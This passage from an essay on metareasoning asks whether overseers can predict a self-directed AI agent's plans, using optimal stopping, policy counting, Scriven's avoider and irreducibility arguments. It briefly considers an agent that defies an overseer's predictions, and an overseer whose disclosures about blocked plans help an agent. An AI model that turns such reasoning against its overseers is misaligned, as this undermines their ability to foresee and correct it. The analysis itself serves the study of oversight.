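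The rule fails because the agent can take option 2 without examining it. With a fallback of 0, the agent can examine option 1 and, if it is bad, take option 2 anyway, which avoids a second examination. If the agent had to examine option 2 before taking it, starting with option 1 would be worth only 0.95. With a fallback of 1, being able to skip the examination doesn't help, because an unexamined option 2 is worth no more than the fallback.

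With more options, the order can change partway through a run. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) describes an example by the economist Laura Doval with three boxes, A, B and C. The optimal searcher opens A first, then chooses the order of B and C based on what it found in A. This is a small example of premise 1 in an agent that simply makes the best use of its resources.

Finding the best order also becomes hard. Fu and colleagues prove that finding the optimal policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The problem is NP-hard even when each box can contain only 0, ½ or 1 and everything about the policy except the order is easy to determine. They also give an efficient method for finding a policy whose payoff is as close to the best as one likes. This helps someone designing an agent, but it helps less with predicting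 one, because different orders can have similar payoffs. In the example with a fallback of 0, the wrong order earns 1.0125 instead of 1.05, or 96% of the best payoff, so a method that guarantees 95% could return either order.

The amount of information each computation would yield is not enough to predict which one an agent will choose. In the three-option example, each of the two examinations settles a 50/50 question, so both yield exactly one bit. Tuisov proves that in other problems the most informative computation can have an arbitrarily small fraction of the value of the best one.

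### Shortcuts, and why agents need them

Under the *myopic policy*, the agent chooses as though it could perform at most one more computation. This is Russell and Wefald's shortcut expressed in terms of the decision problem. The policy takes little computation to apply, but the agent often stops too early, because it may need more than one result to change its mind.

The agent with the two success rates illustrates the problem. At the start, one sample is worth taking even to a myopic agent. Half the time it produces a lead of 1, which raises the expected payoff from 1/2 to 5/9, so the average gain is about 0.028, against a cost of 0.005. But at a lead of 1, no single further sample can improve the choice, because option 2 will still be at least as good as option 1 even if the sample is a failure and produces a tie. The myopic agent therefore stops, and picks the better option two thirds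 of the time. The optimal agent continues to a lead of 2 and picks it four fifths of the time. After costs, the myopic agent earns about 0.523 on average and the optimal agent 0.532.

Hay and colleagues prove that if the myopic policy would compute in some state, the optimal policy would too. The myopic policy is easy to calculate, so an observer can use it to identify states in which an optimal agent will certainly keep thinking.

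A less short-sighted rule, the "blinkered" policy, can plan any number of computations but only about one option at a time. On problems with 25 options, it beat every other method tested. A modified Go program stopped simulating when further simulations seemed to have little value and saved the unused ones for later moves. It won up to 64% of its games against the original program.

These rules are approximations because exact metareasoning defeats its own purpose. According to Tuisov, solving the equations for the optimal policy is generally as difficult as solving the original search problem. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) describes choosing computations as always harder, in general, than the underlying problem. Lin and colleagues prove that for a broad class of planning problems the extra difficulty is at most polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power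 of the time needed to solve the original. They still call optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical", for three reasons. Choosing computations takes appreciable time, so the agent would have to decide how long to spend choosing, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. Setting up the exact problem may require running the planner to completion, which would leave nothing to decide. The theory also assumes that the agent knows in advance how its planner will progress, which it doesn't.

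Real agents therefore follow metalevel policies that are at best roughly optimal. An overseer who calculates what the ideal agent would do may be wrong about the real one, even if the overseer knows the real agent's options and beliefs and how much it loses by computing.

### Learning when to think

A designer who can't calculate a good metalevel policy can train one with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many courses of action and shifts towards those that bring more reward. Here the courses of action are sequences of computations, and the reward reflects how good the final decision was.

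Hay's thesis *Principles of Metalevel Control* applied this to the board game Hex. The program played by tree search, simulating possible continuations and building a tree of the positions it had considered. A metalevel policy chose each computation based on the current tree. Hay started the policy from UCT, a standard hand-written rule for choosing which line to simulate, and used reinforcement learning to adjust it. The learned policies outperformed UCT when the program could run only a small number of computations, which is presumably when choosing them well matters most.

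*DeepJEPA* (2026) describes a planner that imagines the results of candidate actions before choosing among them. It can refine each imagined step up to four times. The only choice it learns to make about its own computation is when to stop refining. A trained component predicts how much another refinement would help, and the planner continues only while the prediction exceeds a set threshold, so hard steps get more computation than easy ones.

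Developers of reasoning models seldom train a separate component of this kind. When they reward a model for correct final answers, they also reward whatever habits of checking, backtracking and stopping led to those answers, so the model acquires something like a metalevel policy. That policy may not be a good one. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a finding by Fan and colleagues that when reasoning models divide a shared budget among several problems, they respond only weakly to how many points each problem is worth.

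Learning makes an overseer's task harder in one respect. Russell's Othello program followed a formula that anyone could read, but a learned policy consists of numerical weights. Nobody has written down the beliefs or the penalty for thinking that would explain its choices, and the weights may not correspond to any consistent set of beliefs and penalties.

### What an overseer could calculate

An overseer in the best possible position knows that the agent with the two success rates is optimal, and knows its options, beliefs and costs. Before the run starts, this overseer can work out what the agent will do at every possible lead. They can also work out that it will end with one of two plans, each with probability 1/2, that it will choose the better option 80% of the time, and that it will take 3.6 samples on average. But they can't predict how many samples this run will take or which plan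 it will end with, because both depend on results that don't exist yet.

The results in that example come from chance. When an agent checks a lemma, mathematics already determines the answer, but an overseer who hasn't checked the lemma is just as unable to say what the agent will do next. Premise 3 is about whether the overseer could find out with less work than it would take to do what the agent does.

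An overseer who doesn't know the metalevel policy can still use the bound on the average amount of thinking. The proof assumes only that the agent does at least as well by thinking as it would by stopping at once, so the bound also covers many agents that are not optimal. If the average is at most 16.7 samples, no more than one run in ten can last 167 samples or longer, because more such runs would push the average above 16.7. The bound doesn't cover an agent that wastes effort on worthless computations, so the overseer can guarantee a limit on its thinking only by imposing a budget.

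Small mistakes about the agent can matter a good deal. If the penalty for each sample is 0.004 rather than 0.005, the optimal agent waits for a lead of 3 instead of 2 and takes 7 samples on average instead of 3.6. But any penalty from 0.0045 to 0.008 produces the same behaviour. An overseer can't tell whether a small mistake matters without doing the calculation.

The overseer may also lack access to the state. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) points out that an agent planning by tree search knows exactly which positions it has examined and what it found. An overseer with the same record would be equally well informed. In models of human cognitive control, however, the controlling part of the mind has to infer from indirect signals what perception and memory are doing. If an agent is built like that, a complete record of what its controller saw would explain the controller's choices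 but omit part of what determines the next result.

An overseer with partial knowledge can still narrow down what the agent will do. In the three-option example, an overseer who knows everything except the fallback's value can't tell which option the agent will examine first, but can calculate how that depends on the fallback. The agent will start with option 1 if the fallback is below 0.4 and with option 2 if it is between 0.4 and 1.35. If the fallback is above 1.35, the agent will take it without further thought.

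## Counting the reasoning paths and the plans they reach

Premise 2 says that a self-directed agent's possible reasoning paths are too many for anyone to list. This is easy to believe, since the number of paths multiplies with every step. But the argument's conclusion is that self-direction enlarges a set of plans, and a huge number supports it only if it counts members of the right set. Three sets are easy to confuse:

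- The *examined* plans are those the agent considers during one run.
- The *reachable* plans are those it could end with, within its budget, on some input and some random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices).
- The *open* plans are those an overseer cannot rule out, given what they know.

Suppose the server agent examines three plans for freeing disk space and picks one. Its reachable plans include those three and whatever it would do if the disks held other files, or if one of those files contained a misleading instruction. If no input would ever lead the agent to email the whole company, that plan is not reachable, but it is still open if an overseer knows too little about the agent to rule it out. The argument's conclusion is about open plans because those are the ones an overseer might fail to foresee.

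### Searching wide and searching deep

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, put the number of legal moves in a typical chess position at about 30 and distinguished two kinds of program. A type A program follows every line of play to a set depth. A type B program selects the lines that look worth following and takes them further. (A line includes the opponent's replies, so it is a plan together with the responses the program expects.)

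Suppose a program can visit at most 837,930 positions, each with 30 possible moves. It can follow every line for four moves, counting each side's moves separately, since 30 + 30^2 + 30^3 + 30^4 = 837,930. If it instead keeps only two moves in each position, it can search 18 moves deep, but not 19.

| | Every move, 4 deep | Two moves per position, 18 deep |
|---|---|---|
| Positions visited | 837,930 | 524,286 |
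| Lines examined | 810,000 | 262,144 |
| Legal lines of that length | 810,000 | about 3.9 × 10^26 |

Anyone who knows the starting position can list the wide search's 810,000 lines before it begins. The deep search examines only about a third as many lines, but which ones depends on the moves it keeps. An overseer who doesn't know how it chooses those moves can't rule out any of the 3.9 × 10^26 lines it could examine.

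The depth of 18 assumes that the program can pick its two moves without visiting the positions after the other 28. If it has to visit all 30 before choosing, it can search only 14 moves deep on the same budget, and there are still about 4.8 × 10^20 legal lines of that length.

The size of the open set also depends on what the overseer wants to foresee. If only the next move matters, there are 30 possibilities whether the program searches wide or deep. But the deep search can play only one of the two moves it kept, so an overseer who knows which two has a much shorter list than an overseer of the wide search.

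This deep search is only partly self-directed, since somebody has set its width and depth in advance. Human players vary both. Shannon describes an experiment in which the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud. One master examined 16 lines, ranging from one to nine moves long, and considered 44 positions in all.

### What a selective search misses

In the example, the deep and wide searches each examine plans that the other misses. The deep search is selective and examines only 16 of the 810,000 four-move lines, while the wide search examines all of them but goes no further than the fourth move.

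Shannon warned that a selection rule should not throw out moves that merely look bad, such as leaving a piece where the opponent can take it, because these moves are often very strong. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, selective programs were the most popular until the 1970s, when faster machines and better algorithms made type A programs stronger. Most programs today are closer to type A, with some selectivity.

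Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, measured the loss with UCT, the tree-search rule that Hay later used as a starting point for learned policies. At each position, UCT follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c √(log n / m),

where Q is the move's average result so far, n is the number of visits to the position, m is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c is a constant. Promising moves therefore get more attention, but neglected ones eventually get another look. UCT had helped produce the first program to play Go at master level on a small board. In chess, even with a good program's method of evaluating positions and 50,000 rounds of search, it was only about as strong as a full search two moves deep.

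Ramanujan and colleagues suspected that the cause lay in positions where one natural-looking move gives the opponent a forced advantage. A search that mostly explores other lines can miss the reply that secures this advantage. They found signs of such traps in 52% of 50 grandmaster games by looking for positions where full searches to depths of two and eight gave sharply different values for the best move. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) describes a family of artificial games, modelled on features of chess, in which UCT-style planning can choose worse moves when it searches more.

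An overseer therefore can't assume that a self-directed agent will notice even the obvious plan. If the server agent goes straight to the old configuration files, it may never consider deleting the temporary files, and that omission may surprise the staff as much as the plan it found.

### Counting ways of responding to results

The chess example counts lines, but counting the policies that might generate an agent's choices gives much larger numbers. Suppose an agent working on a proof can check the lemma, ask a second worker, or try a different approach. Each of these computations either succeeds or fails, and the agent performs exactly four computations in total.

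There are 3^4 = 81 sequences of computations, and a fixed procedure follows one of them whatever happens. A self-directed agent needs a choice for every situation it might face. It makes one choice at the start, and then needs two for the second step (one for each result of the first), four for the third and eight for the fourth. That makes 15 choices with three options each, so there are

3^15 = 14,348,907

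possible policies. Aras, Dutech and Charpillet (2007), in *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps*, give the general formula for agents that choose actions in response to observations. With A actions, R possible results and k steps, the number of policies is A raised to the power (R^k − 1)/(R − 1). The exponent itself grows exponentially. A fifth step would raise the number of sequences from 81 to 243, and the number of policies from 14 million to about 620 trillion.

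These figures depend on what counts as a different policy. If the agent may also stop early, there are 155,692,849 policies. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) defines a policy over every possible history of actions and results, including histories that the policy would never produce. Under this definition, the four-step example has 259 histories and so 3^259 policies. Most of these policies differ only in what the agent would do after histories it never reaches.

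### One agent has one policy

The obvious objection to using these numbers is that they describe all the agents somebody might build, while an overseer deals with one agent, which has one policy. The 14 million also counts policies rather than reasoning paths. A path consists of four computations and their results. Each step has six possible combinations of computation and result, so there are only 6^4 = 1,296 paths. A single policy can produce only 16 of them, one for each pattern of successes and failures.

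A fixed procedure can also produce 16 paths, because the same computations can have different results. Self-direction doesn't increase the number of paths, but it allows them to contain up to eight different sequences of computations instead of one.

This objection seems to identify a real error in the simple version of the argument, but the overseer's problem remains, because the overseer may not know which policy the agent has. Suppose the overseer watches one complete run, seeing every computation and result, and then wants to know what could happen on another problem of the same kind. If the agent follows a fixed procedure, the overseer now knows its four computations, and 16 paths remain open. If the agent is self-directed, the run has revealed only four of its 15 choices. If the first result differs from the one in the observed run, the next three steps could go in any of 6^3 = 216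 ways. If the results first differ at the second step, there are 36 possibilities, and if they first differ at the third, there are six. If the first three results are the same, only the last result is open, which adds two more possibilities and brings the total to 260.

| What the overseer knows | Open paths, fixed procedure | Open paths, self-directed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Only which kind of system it is | 1,296 | 1,296 |
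| One complete run | 16 | 260 |
| The whole procedure or policy | 16 | 16 |

The two systems differ only in the middle row, where the overseer has partial knowledge. One run is enough to learn a fixed procedure. Learning the self-directed policy takes at least eight runs, since each run shows only one of the eight choices for the last step. With 20 steps, it would take at least 524,288 runs. Real policies are usually more regular. If an agent always changes its approach after two failures, for example, an overseer will notice fairly soon. An overseer who guesses the pattern won't need to see every case, but the guess may be wrong in a situation no one has observed.

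The number of policies is also a poor measure of what adaptive choice can achieve. Krieg, Novak and Ullrich (2026), in *On the power of adaption and randomization 2*, study methods that estimate an unknown quantity from a limited number of measurements. An adaptive method chooses each measurement based on the results of earlier ones, so there are vastly more adaptive methods than fixed ones. Yet for a large class of linear problems with a symmetric set of possible inputs, a classical result shows that adaptive choice without randomness reduces the worst-case error by at most a constant factor. Recent examples show that adaptive choice can help randomised methods much more. Planning a server clean-up is not a linear estimation problem, so the classical result is only a reason to be cautious about inferring greater power from a larger number of policies.

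Some tasks require using earlier results. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the nationality of a film's director. The second search needs the name that the first one returns, so repeating a single search won't work. But a fixed procedure can also handle this case if somebody writes "look up the director, then look up that person's nationality". The first result determines whom the second step looks up, but it doesn't change the order or number of steps.

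### "It is still a fixed program"

A more basic objection is that a self-directed agent is a fixed program, since nobody rewrites it during the run. Given the same input and random seed, it will perform the same computations, so it can reach only one plan. "Self-directed" would then describe how the program looks from outside, and the contrast with fixed procedures would disappear.

The premise of this objection is correct, and early writers on computing accepted it. Shannon noted that the designer of a chess program "can calculate the move that the machine will choose in any position", and so in a sense can play as well as the machine. But he added that the calculation would take too long to be practical, and that given equal time the machine might well play better. Ada Lovelace had remarked that Babbage's Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing (1950)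 replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not calculated carefully enough what to expect. He thought the view that machines can't surprise anyone rests on the false assumption that a person who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once.

So the objection shows that the reachable set need not grow, but it doesn't apply to the open set. It also doesn't undermine the definition of a fixed procedure. "Write ten proofs and submit the best" specifies the steps directly, whereas a self-directed agent's program specifies a rule for choosing steps. To work out those steps, someone has to apply the rule to results they may not have. This doesn't establish how much work that must take.

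An agent that is a program can't follow every conceivable policy. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian distinguish an agent function, an abstract rule giving an action for every history of inputs, from an agent program, which has to run on a real machine. For a given machine, most agent functions have no program that computes them in time. A machine with 8 megabytes of memory can hold at most 2^(2^26) different programs. In the example with three computations and two results, the policies outnumber those programs once the agent takes 26 steps or more. An overseer who knows the size of the machine therefore knows that it can't implement most conceivable policies. But the overseer still doesn't know which policies remain, and there could be as many as 2^(2^26) of them, a number with about 20 million digits.

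### Deriving the policy

An overseer might do better by assuming that the agent is rational. If the overseer also knows the agent's beliefs and costs, the agent's policy follows from them and nobody needs to watch it. The 14 million possible policies reduce to one, or to a few equally good ones.

This works in small cases. The three-option problem in which the agent's first step depended on the fallback has nine states, and Hay and colleagues solved it exactly. For the agent that starts out thinking every success rate equally likely, they also show that the time to calculate the optimal policy grows only with the square of 1/c, where c is the cost of a sample. At a cost of 0.005, this agent takes at most 47 samples, which can come out in about 1.4 × 10^14 different sequences. Only the numbers of successes and failures matter to the agent, so a table with 1,176 entries covers every situation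 it can face.

Other cases are much worse. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* analyses three decisions that most metareasoning systems have to make in some form. One is how to divide thinking time among several problems when the agent can gradually improve its answer to each. Even this is NP-complete, and another of the three is PSPACE-hard in general, which researchers believe is harder still. Real agents also only approximate the ideal policy, so an overseer who derived it might still not know the policy the agent follows.

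### Learned policies and chance

A language model's policy comes from training, so there may be no formula to derive. The model also normally chooses each piece of text (a token) at random, according to probabilities it calculates. Unless developers cut off the unlikely tokens, almost any text has some chance of appearing, so the reachable set includes practically every plan that anyone could write down. This is true both for a self-directed agent and for a fixed procedure built from the same model. To be useful, the definition of the reachable set needs a threshold, such as including only plans that turn up at least once in a thousand runs.

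Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure how much smaller the set of probable texts is than the set of possible ones. Their branching factor is the effective number of choices for the next token. A factor of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Training a model to be a helpful assistant can reduce the factor at the start of its output from 12 to 1.2. On a set of science questions, a large reasoning model had a factor of 1.23, and a comparable model that answered more directly had a factor of 1.28.

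The reasoning model is more predictable per token by those figures, but it can still produce a wider range of texts if it writes more. If it writes 1,000 tokens, a factor of 1.23 gives 1.23^1000, or about 10^90, effectively different texts. If the other model needs only 200 tokens, its factor of 1.28 gives about 10^21. Both numbers are tiny fractions of the possible texts, but still far too many to list. They count wordings, however, and many wordings lead to the same plan. Yang and colleagues also found that unexpected feedback, such as an event that spoiled part of the model's plan, raised the branching factor. If that holds for agents in general, an overseer's list is likely to be least complete when something has gone wrong.

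Does training a model to reason enlarge its reachable set? Researchers usually test this by counting the problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts, which is a rough substitute for counting plans. The results conflict:

- In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model answered 29 school mathematics problems correctly only after training. The untrained model could already solve all 29 when it had 64 attempts at each.
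- *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used an artificial task whose ordinary solutions were too long for the space allowed. On the hardest problems the original model practically never succeeded, even with 1,024 attempts, while the trained model did so reliably within 16.
- *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal specifications for programs. Within 256 attempts, the trained model alone solved 33 problems and its starting model alone solved one.

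Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found that some problems became solvable during training, but more stopped being solvable. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, while the success rate on a single attempt barely changed. They attribute this to training reinforcing solutions the model already finds at the expense of rarer ones.

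Small differences in such counts call for caution. Zhai and colleagues report that training an agent to use a search tool made five of 100 sequential search problems newly solvable, while the agent lost the ability to solve one. But on 100 mathematics problems that the training did not cover, the agent gained three and lost three, which is probably mostly chance. A problem that a model solves once in a hundred attempts on average will look unreachable in more than half of tests with 64 attempts. Together, the studies suggest that training for reasoning can expand or shrink what a model can reach. They don't support the claim that it simply adds plans to those the model had before.

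### Policies that nobody can read or afford to run

Premise 2 therefore bears on the conclusion only through what the overseer knows about the policy. UCT is self-directed because its results determine where it looks next, but its rule fits on one line. In a small game, an overseer with a computer could list every plan UCT might settle on. An overseer who has a trained agent's weights can't tell from them what the agent will do after a failed check of the lemma, and has to run the agent or watch it to find out.

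Watching an agent may not be enough to predict its plans. Turing described a program that used only 1,000 units of storage on the Manchester computer and answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a number they had not tried. Although the program was fixed, someone who saw only its replies could rule out almost no answer to the next number. An overseer who can see an agent's computations as well as its final plan has more information, but still has to generalise from the cases they have seen.

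Suppose the agent settles on a certain harmful plan once in 10,000 runs. An overseer needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing that plan at least once. On one machine, this takes a little over eight hours if each run takes a second, and about three and a half years if each run takes an hour. The policy and the number of reachable plans are the same in both cases.

Fixed procedures can have both problems. If a language model writes the ten proofs and grades them, its weights are no easier to read, and writing the proofs may take just as long. The fixed procedure's remaining advantage is that the overseer knows the model will write ten proofs and then grade them, and that nothing in the first proof can make it do something else.

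## Whether reasoning can be predicted without running it

According to premise 3, predicting which reasoning path an agent will take requires at least as much computation as running the agent. Vinge's Principle and Yampolskiy's proof don't settle this, because both depend on a gap in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. Philosophers in the 1960s, and later computer scientists, looked for limits that would apply even to a very able predictor with complete knowledge of a deterministic system.

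### The predictor and the avoider

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, describes a contest between a predictor, who tries to foresee a choice, and an avoider, who makes it. The avoider has at least two options and cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option it gets. It also knows everything the predictor knows about it and has time to work out the implications before choosing.

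Suppose the predictor's information implies that the avoider will turn left. The avoider has the same information, reaches the same prediction, and turns right. The predictor can therefore draw only a false prediction from the information, or none. Expecting this and reversing the prediction doesn't help, because the avoider reaches the same final prediction and defies it. Scriven adds that a computer could play the avoider, since the motive is easy to program.

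Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a hidden premise in this proof. The predictor must be able to finish its calculation, or its failure shows only that it lacked computing power. The avoider must also be able to finish, or it can't duplicate the prediction. But how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the predictor and the avoider each need one more step than the other has. A predictor with 1,001 steps can predict an avoider with 1,000, but an avoider with 1,002 can escape that predictor. No pair of step budgets lets both finish. The proof assumes that such a pair exists. Lewis and Richardson could find no reason to believe this assumption, and they thought the strange conclusion it led to was a good reason to reject it.

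Even without the hidden premise, for every predictor there is some avoider who escapes. Scriven needed the stronger claim that a single avoider escapes every predictor. The first claim does not imply the second. Similarly, every number has a larger one, but no number is larger than all the others.

One could defend the stronger claim by imagining an unlimited avoider, which delays its choice until it has either duplicated the prediction or found that the predictor cannot finish. This avoider would escape any predictor that can do only a finite amount of calculation. Lewis and Richardson reply that if the avoider can be unlimited, so can the predictor. If either finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the hidden premise would be true. If the premise is false, neither ever stops, so the avoider must be able to calculate forever. They accept that an avoider's limit could be arbitrarily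 high, but not that an avoider could have no limit.

An agent that wanted to defy its overseer's predictions would therefore need to know what the overseer knows and have enough computing power to duplicate the overseer's work. Overseers who control the agent's computing budget can try to keep more computing power for themselves. Most reasoning also has nothing to do with evasion. An agent checking a lemma has no motive to defy a prediction that it would do so, and Scriven grants that the theorem doesn't apply without that motive.

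More computing power would not help a predictor who had to reveal the prediction. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box that flashes red when given the prediction "green", and green when given the prediction "red". The box doesn't need to simulate anybody to do this, so the predictor's speed makes no difference. Overseers can usually keep their predictions secret, but an overseer who tells an agent which plan they have blocked, and then lets it try again, gives up some of that secrecy.

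### The halting problem and Lloyd's proof

According to Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, the philosopher Victor Gijsbers traced the paradox to Turing's theorem on the halting problem. Turing proved that no method can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a method existed, someone could write an avoider program that applied the method to itself, then stopped if the answer was "runs for ever" and ran for ever if the answer was "stops". On Gijsbers's account, even a predictor outside the universe would fail against an avoider that could carry out the same method of prediction.

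Takács concludes that no deterministic system can ever be predicted, which goes much too far. A kitchen timer is deterministic, and anyone can predict when it will ring. Turing's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but not a good method for a particular one. There is also still disagreement about what explains the paradox, and Dorst argues in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that the existing solutions are inadequate.

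The physicist Seth Lloyd applied the same theorem to decisions. *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) defines a decider as anything that takes in a problem, processes it and answers yes or no. No method can predict, for every decider and every problem, whether the decider will answer yes, answer no or never answer, because such a method would solve the halting problem.

Real deciders have deadlines, so Lloyd next supposes that silence at the deadline counts as "no". Prediction is then always possible, because one can run the decider until the deadline and see what it does. Whether a general method could be quicker is a separate question, which Lloyd answers with an argument that Hartmanis and Stearns developed in 1965:

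1. Number all the deciders and all the problems. Imagine a table that shows how each decider answers each problem by the deadline.
2. Suppose a predictor could work out any entry in the table before the deadline.
3. Build a contrarian decider. Given problem 1, it uses the predictor to find decider 1's answer to problem 1, and gives the opposite answer. It treats problem 2 and decider 2 in the same way, and so on.
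4. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so the contrarian also meets the deadline. It must therefore be somewhere in the table, say as decider 500.
5. Given problem 500, it must give the opposite of decider 500's answer. But it is decider 500, so it would have to contradict itself.

No predictor can therefore work out every entry before the deadline. A general predictor must sometimes take longer than the decider it is predicting.

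The proof allows for a predictor that is faster on almost every decision, and for one that is faster on every decision a particular decider makes. It therefore doesn't support Lloyd's stronger statement of the result, that anyone who wants to know a decision "has to put in at least as much effort as the decider". Lloyd himself gives an example of faster prediction. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife had learned his habit and knew all along what he would order, without having to repeat his deliberation.

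No proof of this kind can rule out a shortcut for a single decision. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) points out that the fastest program for any one finite case just prints the answer, though someone has to find the answer before writing that program. Theorems about prediction therefore have to cover an endless series of cases, while an overseer usually cares about one agent and a limited range of tasks.

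The general theorem is more relevant if the server agent can write and run its own programs. To predict every answer such an agent might give, an overseer would have to predict what any program it might run would do, which requires something close to a general predictor. Premise 3 is therefore true for this agent in the worst case, but it may still be false for nearly all of the agent's work, if that work is as regular as Lloyd's lunches.

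### Irreducible computation

Stephen Wolfram, who studied simple programs called cellular automata, conjectured that most systems allow no shortcut for predicting their behaviour. The simplest cellular automata consist of a row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Wolfram numbered the 256 possible rules.

Under Rule 254, a cell becomes black if it or either neighbour is black. Starting from a single black cell, the row has 2n + 1 black cells after n steps, so anyone can describe the millionth row without working out the rows before it. Under Rule 30, a cell becomes black if its left neighbour is black and the cell and its right neighbour are both white, or if its left neighbour is white and at least one of the other two is black. From the same start, successive rows have 1, 3, 3, 6, 4 and 9 black cells.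 Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, describes the behaviour of rules like this as apparently random, with no evident way to work out a later row except by working out the earlier ones.

Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find its state after n steps is to go through all the steps before it. Zwirn and Delahaye saw that this is too strict, because a program could compute a slightly altered version of every state and correct only the last one. It would avoid the true intermediate states but save little work. In their definition, a function f is irreducible if every program that can compute f(n) for all n produces, along the way, something close to f(1), f(2) and so on in order. "Close" means that a single fixed program could recover the true values in much less time than an average step takes. They prove that no program can compute an irreducible function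 more than a constant factor faster than the most efficient step-by-step method.

If an agent's reasoning were irreducible in this sense, that theorem would come very close to premise 3. But when Zwirn and Delahaye wrote, nobody had proved that any function meets the definition, although they listed candidates such as Rule 30 and the sequence of prime numbers. Twelve years later, Zwirn still called the existence of irreducible functions an open problem. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) also cites work suggesting that irreducibility depends on how the problem is represented, so a process with no shortcut in one description may have one in another.

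Irreducibility limits how few steps a prediction can take, but an overseer with a faster computer can still perform those steps sooner than the agent does. If the overseer's computer were ten times as fast, it could simulate an hour of the agent's reasoning in six minutes. This constant-factor speedup partly answers Wiener's worry about understanding a machine too late, provided that the overseer has the faster computer and enough time on it to repeat all the agent's work.

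The overseer's copy also needs the same inputs as the agent. If the agent searches the web halfway through a run, the copy must receive the pages that the agent will receive. Ismael makes a similar, general point about physics. In a deterministic universe, a collection of earlier events fixes a later one only if nothing else exists to interfere, and nobody inside the universe can collect enough information to rule out interference. An overseer could predict the agent's response to every page they thought of and still not have predicted its response to the page it receives.

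### John Smith's breakfast

Premise 3 is about how much computation a prediction takes. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, ask instead what a successful prediction has to contain. They imagine a cook, John Smith, who chooses each morning from thousands of breakfasts. Sometimes he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. One night, scientists scan his apartment and brain perfectly, lock the data in a safe with a powerful computer, and leave the computer to simulate what he will do. The story's world is deterministic, and the computer correctly predicts the omelette.

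Krumm and Müller argue that whether John chose freely depends on whether anything in the simulation corresponded to his memory of his wife, not on whether the simulation finished before or after breakfast. If the computer predicted the omelette by unrelated means, John might well worry that his thoughts had played no part in the decision. But he has some claim to be the source of his choice if every successful simulation must include a counterpart of those thoughts.

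They call this property *computational sourcehood*. A process has it if, typically, one can reproduce its outputs only by simulating all its relevant parts almost exactly, step by step, however long that takes. They conjecture that every universal computer, which can run any program from a description of it, reproduces the outputs of most programs in this way.

Krumm and Müller didn't prove the conjecture, and they had trouble even stating it exactly. The conjecture can't cover all programs. One program might compute an enormous prime number, discard it and print nothing, whatever its input. A universal computer could recognise that program and print nothing straight away. It is also hard to define when a computer contains a simulation. If any computable way of reading its memory is allowed, an ordinary clock contains a simulation of every program, because the reading procedure can do the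 whole computation itself. Allowing only easy ways of reading would exclude a computer that follows a program faithfully but encrypts its memory.

If the conjecture is true of a reasoning agent, an overseer who predicts its plan exactly will also have reproduced the thinking behind it, and might learn something by inspecting that thinking. But as with the encrypted computer, the thinking could be in a form the overseer can't read. And if an agent reasons at length but then does what it always does, like the program that discards its prime number, an overseer could predict its plan without reproducing any of the reasoning.

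### Exact and coarse predictions

Rule 30 is a fixed procedure. Every cell follows the same rule at every step, and someone can set the number of steps in advance. If Rule 30 turns out to be irreducible, a fixed procedure can be as hard to shortcut as any self-directed agent. Lloyd's proof also covers every kind of decider. So even the strongest version of premise 3 doesn't show that self-direction makes an agent harder to predict.

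These results also concern exact prediction, but a less precise prediction is often enough for an overseer. Under Rule 30, black cells spread by at most one cell per step, so after 1,000 steps from a single black cell, an overseer can know without running the program that every cell more than 1,000 places away is still white. An overseer can also make vague predictions about Scriven's avoider. If the avoider has 100 options, the prediction that it will not choose the hundredth is probably correct.

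*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) takes this point further. Nobody can follow every air molecule in a room, but the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of the air as a whole. The paper concludes that irreducibility is not absolute and reflects our failure to find the right variables. This seems hasty, because the gas law makes the molecules' exact positions no easier to calculate. But an overseer may need only general knowledge of what an agent will do. The staff who run the servers may not need to know the agent's several hundred commands if they can establish that none of them will touch the backups.

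But a coarser question isn't always easier. In John Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton, cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Whether a pattern will eventually die out is a yes-or-no question, but Zwirn notes that no algorithm can answer it for every starting pattern. An overseer who asks whether an agent will *ever* touch the backups may be asking a question of this kind. If the question covers only the next 1,000 steps, anyone who has the agent's inputs can answer it by running the agent.

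### When the agent decides how long to think

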